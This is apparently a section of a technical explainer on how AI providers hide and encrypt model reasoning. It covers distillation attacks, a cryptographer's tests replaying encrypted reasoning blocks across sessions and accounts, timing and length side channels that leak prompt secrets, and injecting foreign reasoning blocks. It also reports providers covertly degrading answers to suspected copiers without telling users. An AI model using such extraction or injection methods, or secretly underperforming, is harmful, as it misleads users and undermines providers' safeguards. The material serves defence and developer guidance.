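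The best evidence of what copiers were getting comes from October, when Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods had cut the data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The methods include limits on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and bans and usage caps for persistent offenders. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports the same result, quoting the number of extracted reasoning tokens as "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

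This is good news for Anthropic, but it also means that copiers had been extracting large amounts of Claude's reasoning while it was officially hidden. Replacing the reasoning with a summary had not been enough to stop them, so Anthropic also had to find and block them.

The figure measures how much data copiers collect, and a student model's ability doesn't rise in proportion to that. If a copier used to collect a million pieces of reasoning, a 99% cut would leave 10,000, ten times as many as s1 used. That might be far too few to teach a broad set of new skills but could be plenty to teach one narrow skill to an already capable student. Anthropic also calls the evidence early, and it can only count extraction that it detects or estimates.

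Copiers may have moved to another provider. The Information, citing people with direct knowledge, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on output from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's sources said they had turned to OpenAI because Anthropic had tightened its restrictions and OpenAI's API was easier to exploit. The companies had not confirmed the story, and nobody has published logs or training data that would prove it. On 30 September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to Moonshot.

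If the report is accurate, hiding reasoning helps, but one company can't stop copying alone. The copiers changed providers after losing access to Claude's reasoning, which suggests that the loss mattered to them. They still found another strong model to learn from, whose reasoning was also hidden.

The evidence suggests that hiding reasoning makes copying slower and more expensive, mostly for skills where the visible answer leaves out the method. It doesn't show how large this effect is. A provider could estimate it by training two identical student models on the same questions, giving one the full reasoning and the other only what customers receive. The difference in their scores would be a better measure of the effect than the number of tokens extracted.

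### Blocking and altering responses

Preventing misuse can make a product harder to use, a trade-off that Toner (2026) described to a Senate committee in April. Anthropic puts the false positive rate of its October safeguards at less than 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, a customer who sends 10,000 legitimate requests a day could have up to ten wrongly blocked each day. Most customers could tolerate that, but ten failures might seriously disrupt an agent in the middle of a long task. Anthropic also says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

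A provider can also answer a suspected copier but make the answer less useful for training. Google says it has real-time defences that can degrade a student model's performance, and the September advisory recommends subtly altering responses to suspected copiers. Altering responses wastes the copier's money without revealing how the provider detected them. Google gives no figure for how often it alters honest customers' responses or how much worse those responses become.

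Such mistakes could do more harm than wrongly blocked requests. A developer who gets a refusal can reword the prompt or complain, but one who gets a subtly worse answer may spend days looking for a fault in their own software. According to the advisory, the more advanced copiers already test the quality of the answers they receive to detect countermeasures. Ordinary customers rarely do, so they may be more likely to be fooled than the copiers the provider meant to target.

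In June, Anthropic announced a related hidden measure that would make Claude Fable 5 less effective, without notifying users, when they used it to develop competing models. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, at least 30% of their requests would be affected. Anthropic said that its interventions against distillation, by contrast, would be visible to users.

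Marking outputs would interfere less with the answers. A provider could slightly favour certain words in a pattern that only it can test for, then look for traces of that pattern in a competitor's model. If the mark survived, it would connect the provider's output to the finished model, which account records and similar-sounding answers can't do. Marking doesn't prevent copying, however, and rewriting the text before training could weaken the mark.

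## Encrypted blocks work outside their conversation, and providers restrict them (May to December 2026)

Encryption stops customers from reading a model's reasoning, but the provider's server decrypts any valid block it receives and gives the text to a model. So how well the reasoning stays hidden also depends on which requests the server accepts a block in. Providers required a block to be genuine, but until 2026 they said little about whether the same customer had to send it back in the same conversation.

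### Matthew Green tests the blocks

The cryptographer Matthew Green became curious about encrypted reasoning in May 2026, when a personal AI agent produced an error about the signature in one of Claude's thinking blocks. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, he describes spending a weekend experimenting on the blocks that OpenAI and Anthropic return, largely using OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

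Both companies' blocks appeared to use authenticated encryption. They grew when the model reasoned for longer, and the API rejected any block whose encrypted part Green had altered. Anthropic's format was more complicated. It had several unreadable fields that the server checked against each other, so Green couldn't move a field from one block to another. Despite its name, the `signature` field didn't seem to contain a digital signature.

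Both providers did, however, accept unaltered old blocks in the wrong order, in new sessions and even in a different account. OpenAI also accepted blocks from other models, while Claude models were more restrictive.

A server could accept a block and then ignore it, so Green looked for signs that the model had received the reasoning, and usually found none. But in one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in one session, and the same number appeared unprompted in a new session on another account. Green had less success with secrets that the model had been told not to reveal, because it mostly followed that instruction in the new session too.

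Green inferred that each provider probably encrypts everyone's reasoning with a single global key. The tests show only that the account didn't affect whether a block worked, which would also be true if the provider had a set of keys that its servers could use for any customer. Green worried that for customers with zero data retention, all their reasoning would depend on one key that the provider rarely changes, instead of a key for each account.

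Encryption also doesn't hide how much a model has reasoned. Green showed that a user could work out a secret in a developer's instructions from the length of the reasoning or the time a reply took, even though the model never stated the secret. Better encryption wouldn't fix this, so it's risky for developers to rely on a model to keep a password in its prompt secret.

The providers were not very concerned. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the results, and Green's scripts arrived too late to change that. Anthropic saw no security implications in reusing blocks but said it might warn application developers in its documentation. Green thought the reply reasonable but still recommended that both companies stop blocks from working in other sessions or accounts.

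### Why a block had failed in another organisation

Green's result seems to contradict LiteLLM's incident in February, when OpenAI's encrypted reasoning failed because the gateway had sent it to a different organisation. The most likely explanation is that the deployments in LiteLLM's example ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which may keep separate keys for different organisations or regions even if OpenAI's own API didn't.

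OpenAI may also have changed its rules between February and May. Developers had trouble finding out what the rules were. In the forum thread *How stateless is reasoning.encrypted_content?*, someone asked whether one conversation could move between OpenAI, OpenRouter and Azure. Another user offered a block from their organisation for others to test, but nobody had tried it.

Anthropic had intended Claude's encrypted blocks to work across cloud platforms. When they stopped doing so in January, Anthropic treated it as a fault and fixed it the same morning.

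### The August disclosure

In August, Panfilov and colleagues showed that hidden reasoning could be recovered from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. They also found that developers had exposed private data by publicly sharing session logs that contained encrypted blocks.

All three providers acknowledged the report, and Panfilov and colleagues could not carry out the same attacks afterwards.

The finding about logs is especially worrying because a developer who searched a log for passwords before publishing it would still have missed any that the model had repeated in its encrypted reasoning.

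### How a provider can tie a block to its context

Providers can prevent reuse without giving up stateless requests. According to Panfilov and colleagues, no provider had published a detailed description of its encryption by July 2026, so the following illustrates how such a system could work.

Authenticated encryption can protect some extra information along with the secret text. The provider doesn't have to encrypt this information, but the check value depends on it. A provider could use the customer's account, the model and a hash (a short code) computed from everything that came before the reasoning. When the model finishes its reasoning, the server computes:

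```text
context = account, model, hash(instructions, tools, earlier messages)
ciphertext, check value = encrypt(key, reasoning, context)
```

The application receives the ciphertext and the check value. When it returns them, the server works out the context again from the new request. In the Paris example, the context would include the developer's instructions, the description of `get_weather` and the user's question. If all of these are unchanged, the check value matches and the server can decrypt the reasoning. If someone sends the block from another account or changes the question to one about London, the value doesn't match, even though the block is intact.

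This works even if the provider uses one key for all its customers. A separate key for each account would limit the damage from a leaked key, but it wouldn't stop a customer from moving a block between their own conversations.

A single check value can only pass or fail, which is too inflexible for a real system. Anthropic lets some models use blocks from other models, and its error messages usually show which part of the conversation changed. Its blocks therefore probably contain separate, authenticated records of the model and the earlier text, which the server can compare with the request individually.

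### Anthropic checks the text before a block

Anthropic introduced its new rules, which it calls preserved thinking, with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, less than four months after telling Green that it saw no security implications. The prefix check affects ordinary applications most. It requires the developer's instructions, the tools and every earlier message to be the same as when Claude wrote the block.

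A block's validity depends only on what came before it. If a conversation has ten turns with one thinking block in each, editing the user's message in the fourth turn leaves the first three blocks valid and makes the other seven fail. Adding messages at the end affects none of them. A chat application can also let users rewrite their latest message, or continue a conversation in two different directions, because the text before the existing blocks doesn't change.

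By default, a request that fails the check returns a 400 error, and resending it unchanged won't help. Developers can instead set `prefix_mismatch_behavior` to `drop_block`, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. The API then removes the first block that fails and every thinking block after it, and Claude answers without that reasoning. The response's `input_transformations` field lists the removed blocks if the request includes the beta header for these settings.

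An application can also remove the blocks itself and retry once. It must remove at least the block named in the error and all later ones, but it should keep the text and tool calls from the same responses.

Anthropic applies the check according to when a customer created their account. The cutoff is midnight UTC at the start of 31 August 2026. It limits blocks to one account on a slightly different set of models:

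| Claude models | Prefix check, new accounts | Prefix check, older accounts | Blocks limited to one account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 | Yes | No | No |

Anthropic said it started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there. It first enforced the check for everyone on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. It had warned in September that it planned to do this on future models.

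On older accounts, the other models in the table still receive a block that fails the check. Since 14 September, developers have been able to see these failures listed as `thinking_mismatch_allowed`, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). They can use this to find edits in their production traffic before moving to a stricter model. They can also enforce the check on a request by setting `prefix_mismatch_behavior`.

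The exemption can hide errors from developers who make tools for others. A developer with an old account may test a coding agent successfully, then release it to users with new accounts, for whom the same requests fail. Anthropic advises such developers to test with enforcement turned on.

Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about Mythos 5.1. The migration guide says the model doesn't run the prefix check, but Anthropic later listed it among the models with preserved thinking. Organisations approved to use it should test whether it runs the check before editing a conversation's history.

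### Which models can use another model's reasoning

Anthropic also restricts which models can use a block. Reasoning can generally move to a more capable model but not to a less capable one. These are the rules for the newest models on Anthropic's own API:

| Model that wrote the block | Other models that can use it |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
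| Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 | Each other, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 | Each other |

Some of these transfers don't work on every cloud platform. Blocks from Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models in those lines have no such restriction, and Anthropic says every Claude model can read them.

Anthropic at first said that only the same model or a newer one could use Fable 5.1's blocks. Capability now explains the table better than age does. Haiku 5.5 is newer than Opus 5.5 but can't use its reasoning, while Opus 5.5 can use Haiku 5.5's. Capability doesn't explain every case, since Fable 5.1 can use reasoning from Opus 5.5 but not from Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5.

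If a model can't use a block, the API leaves it out without returning an error or charging for it. Suppose an application plans a repair with Fable 5.1, switches to Opus 5.5 for routine edits and then returns to Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 can't use Fable's reasoning, so it has to work from the visible plan. When Fable 5.1 resumes, it gets both its own earlier reasoning and Opus's, as long as the application keeps sending the complete history. If Sonnet 5.5 had made the edits, Fable 5.1 would get only its own reasoning.

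Applications should therefore keep blocks even when the current model can't use them. The API doesn't treat leaving out those blocks as a change to the conversation, so the remaining ones stay valid. Developers can also have another company's model take a turn and append its text and tool calls to the conversation without losing Claude's earlier reasoning.

Sometimes the developer doesn't choose to switch models. If a Claude model refuses a request and the application falls back to one of the permitted alternatives, the alternative can't read the first model's reasoning and has to answer without it.

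### Limits by account

Since 28 September, when Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5, some models' blocks have worked only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. The account is the customer's organisation on Anthropic's own API, the AWS account on Amazon Bedrock, and the Google Cloud project on Google's version of the service.

Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation on its own platform, or to the same AWS or Google Cloud organisation. A company with a separate AWS account for each team can therefore still move conversations between teams. Anthropic lists no automatic link between different platforms, so a company that uses Bedrock and keeps Anthropic's API as a backup may lose the reasoning when it switches, although the request would still succeed.

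Several models also leave out a block that one account produced and another sends, if Anthropic no longer considers the first account to be in good standing.

### An agent changes its instructions

A code review assistant illustrates the prefix check. Its developer uses Fable 5.1 on an account created in September. The assistant's instructions are to review code and be concise, and the user asks it to check a function called `process()` for performance problems. Claude reasons about the code and replies that the function's approach is fine for small inputs but that large ones need a different method.

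The user then asks Claude to review the code that calls `process()`. The agent detects that the project has a strict policy on type annotations, labels that state what kind of data each part of a program expects. The agent's code adds a rule about them to the `system` field, which holds the original instructions, and sends everything back.

The API rejects the request, with an error that starts like this:

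```text
messages.1.content.0: Invalid `signature` in `thinking` block.
The block is bound to a different conversation.
```

The numbers identify the first block of the second message, which is Claude's reasoning about `process()`. That block is unchanged, but the instructions before it are different. If the developer had chosen `drop_block`, Claude would have reviewed the calling code with the new rule but without its reasoning about the function.

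The solution is to leave the original instructions alone and add the new one to the end of the conversation, after the user's second request:

```json
{
  "role": "system",
  "content": "From now on, every suggestion must include explicit type annotations."
}
```

Claude treats this as an instruction from the developer, not the user. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* says later system messages take precedence over earlier ones, so the agent can also add one to override an old rule. The agent has to keep the new message in every later request, because removing it would change the text before the next thinking block.

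The second method would be better even without the prefix check, because it preserves the cache. Reprocessing a 100,000-token conversation with Fable 5.1 would cost $1.00 at the normal input price, compared with 2.5 cents to read it from the cache.

### Substitutes for other edits

Anthropic offers replacements for most of the edits that now cause errors, but they require different code.

Many agents insert a short reminder before each response and delete it afterwards. Deleting it invalidates any reasoning Claude wrote after the reminder. Developers can instead put the reminder in a system message and set `clear_at`, a beta field, so that Claude receives it for only one turn. The message stays in the stored conversation but adds no cost to later requests.

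Developers can also add or remove tools through system messages. If they know which tools an agent may need, they can declare them all at the start and keep some hidden until later. A newer beta feature lets them add a tool that didn't exist when the conversation began. In an example from Anthropic, the user asks how many orders shipped yesterday, and the application then gives Claude a tool for searching the company's database, leaving the original tool list unchanged.

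Anthropic thinks developer-side compaction is probably the most common reason that applications need changes. Suppose an agent has completed 40 turns, and it replaces the first 35 with a summary but keeps the last five word for word so that Claude has the recent details. The thinking blocks in those five turns now fail the check because the text before them has changed. The agent loses its most recent reasoning, which is probably the part it needs most.

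Since 14 September, Anthropic's API has been able to write the summary itself and return it in a signed block. The application sends this block in place of the old messages, and the reasoning in the recent turns can stay valid. Developers can supply their own summary prompt if the standard one leaves out something important (Anthropic, *Compaction overview*). OpenRouter points out that the simplest kind of compaction, in which the application sends only a summary and the user's new message, is also safe because it leaves no old thinking blocks that could fail.

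An agent that only needs to delete old tool results can have the API do it. Anthropic's *Context editing* explains that the API clears them before the prompt reaches Claude, so the application's own copy of the conversation doesn't change. Anthropic says this never triggers the error.

Secrets and model switches are harder to deal with:

| What the application needs to do | Anthropic's substitute | Reasoning Claude loses |
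|---|---|---|
| Change its instructions | Add a system message | None |
| Show a reminder for one turn | System message with `clear_at` (beta) | None |
| Add or remove tools | Tool changes in a system message (beta) | None |
| Summarise old turns | Compaction by the API (beta) | Reasoning in the summarised turns |
| Delete old tool results | Context editing by the API | None |
| Remove a secret | None, so delete the later thinking blocks too | Everything after the secret first appears |
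| Move to a less capable model | None, but keep the blocks for later | Whatever the new model can't use |

Anthropic tells developers who remove secrets or personal data from a conversation to delete every thinking block after the point where the data first appears. Claude may have repeated the data in any of those blocks, and developers can't read them to check. If a user pastes a password into the second message of a long conversation, removing it could mean losing nearly all of Claude's reasoning. A tool for editing encrypted blocks would be more convenient, but it would have to change text that Anthropic wants to keep secret and unaltered.

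### Whether the limits are worth the trouble

Anthropic uses the prefix check mainly to guard against distillation. It says that altering earlier turns is a common and publicly documented way to extract Claude's reasoning. It lets reasoning move to stronger models but not weaker ones because the weaker ones have weaker safeguards.

The August disclosure strengthens this argument. In May, Green could show that blocks worked outside their original conversation, but not that anyone could do much with them. It's still hard to know how much the prefix check contributes, because the fall in copied data that Anthropic reported in October came from several defences at once.

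The limit on accounts seems the easiest to justify. If someone accidentally publishes a log, a stranger can't use its hidden reasoning from another account. The limit also makes it harder for copiers to move blocks to a new account after a ban. Honest customers lose little, since most keep a conversation in one account or several linked ones. If a developer sends a session to an outside consultant, the consultant can't use the hidden reasoning but still has the messages and tool results.

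The prefix check burdens honest developers more because it affects what they do within their own conversations. Anthropic recommends dropping blocks only as a temporary fix, because Claude then has to repeat some of its work, which can significantly increase output tokens. Several substitutes are still in beta, but the errors they are meant to prevent already affect production software. A framework that supports three providers now needs separate code for changing tools or shortening a conversation with Claude.

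Some of that work was worth doing anyway because it preserves the cache. An application that already only added new messages to the end needed no changes for the prefix check. Developers who use Claude Code or Anthropic's managed agents don't have to do anything either, since those products handle the history. The people who have to make changes are mostly those who built their own systems for managing long conversations, and they also have the least choice about secrets.

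Gateways make it harder to predict whether the prefix check will apply. In September, OpenRouter told its customers that the check didn't apply to their requests. By November, it said that some of its providers were already returning the error and others could start at any time. OpenRouter passes the error on without removing blocks, so customers have to choose `drop_block` themselves.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

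OpenAI and Google have also restricted where reasoning can be used, but have explained less about why. One version of OpenAI's rules on switching models, like Anthropic's one-way rule, stops reasoning from moving to a less capable model.

For compaction, OpenAI refers developers who change a conversation's history to guidance called "Keep the prefix unchanged". The title suggests that developers who edit earlier text can lose the model's reasoning, as they do with Claude. OpenAI can also compact a conversation on its server once it passes a length the developer chooses. This works with storage off, so customers with zero data retention can use it.

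However, OpenAI returns the result as an encrypted item, so a developer who shortens a conversation this way can't read the summary or the reasoning. They should keep the original messages if they might need to check what happened or move the conversation to another provider.

Google's rules for thought signatures set similar limits on edits, models and projects, but it is unclear whether Google introduced them because of the August disclosure.

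The main difference for developers is that, after an edit, Anthropic rejects the request by default, while Google leaves out the reasoning and answers anyway. An error is more disruptive, but the developer can see what to fix. With Google, the only sign may be a worse answer. Anthropic's `drop_block` setting is a reasonable compromise if the developer records what the API removed. OpenAI reports removed reasoning in much the same way.

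### How to treat blocks in logs

Developers can't tell whether an encrypted block contains secrets, so they should treat it as if it contained every secret the model had seen by that point. Anthropic's account limit helps protect blocks from newer models, but not those from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and earlier models. Old logs may contain many of these unprotected blocks.

The application needs the encrypted blocks to continue a conversation, but people reading its logs don't, so it makes sense to keep two copies. The complete copy should have the same access restrictions as the customer's original data, and the application should delete it once nobody will need to resume the conversation. The debugging copy can leave out the encrypted reasoning and keep the messages, tool calls, token counts and any readable summaries. Sensitive data may need to be removed from those messages too.

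Before sharing a log, a developer should remove OpenAI's reasoning items, Anthropic's thinking and redacted thinking blocks, Google's thought signatures, and any encrypted summaries from compaction. With Claude, it is better to remove a whole thinking block than to empty its `signature` field, because Anthropic's API rejects a block with an empty signature if someone later sends the log back.

If a log with encrypted blocks is already public, deleting it won't remove copies that others have made, so the developer should replace any passwords or API keys that were in the conversation, including those they removed from the visible text.

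Green warns that if a chat service lets users insert their own structured data into a conversation, someone could add a genuine encrypted block from elsewhere and influence the model with reasoning that nobody can read. To prevent this, the service should accept only ordinary messages from users and add the reasoning from its own records.
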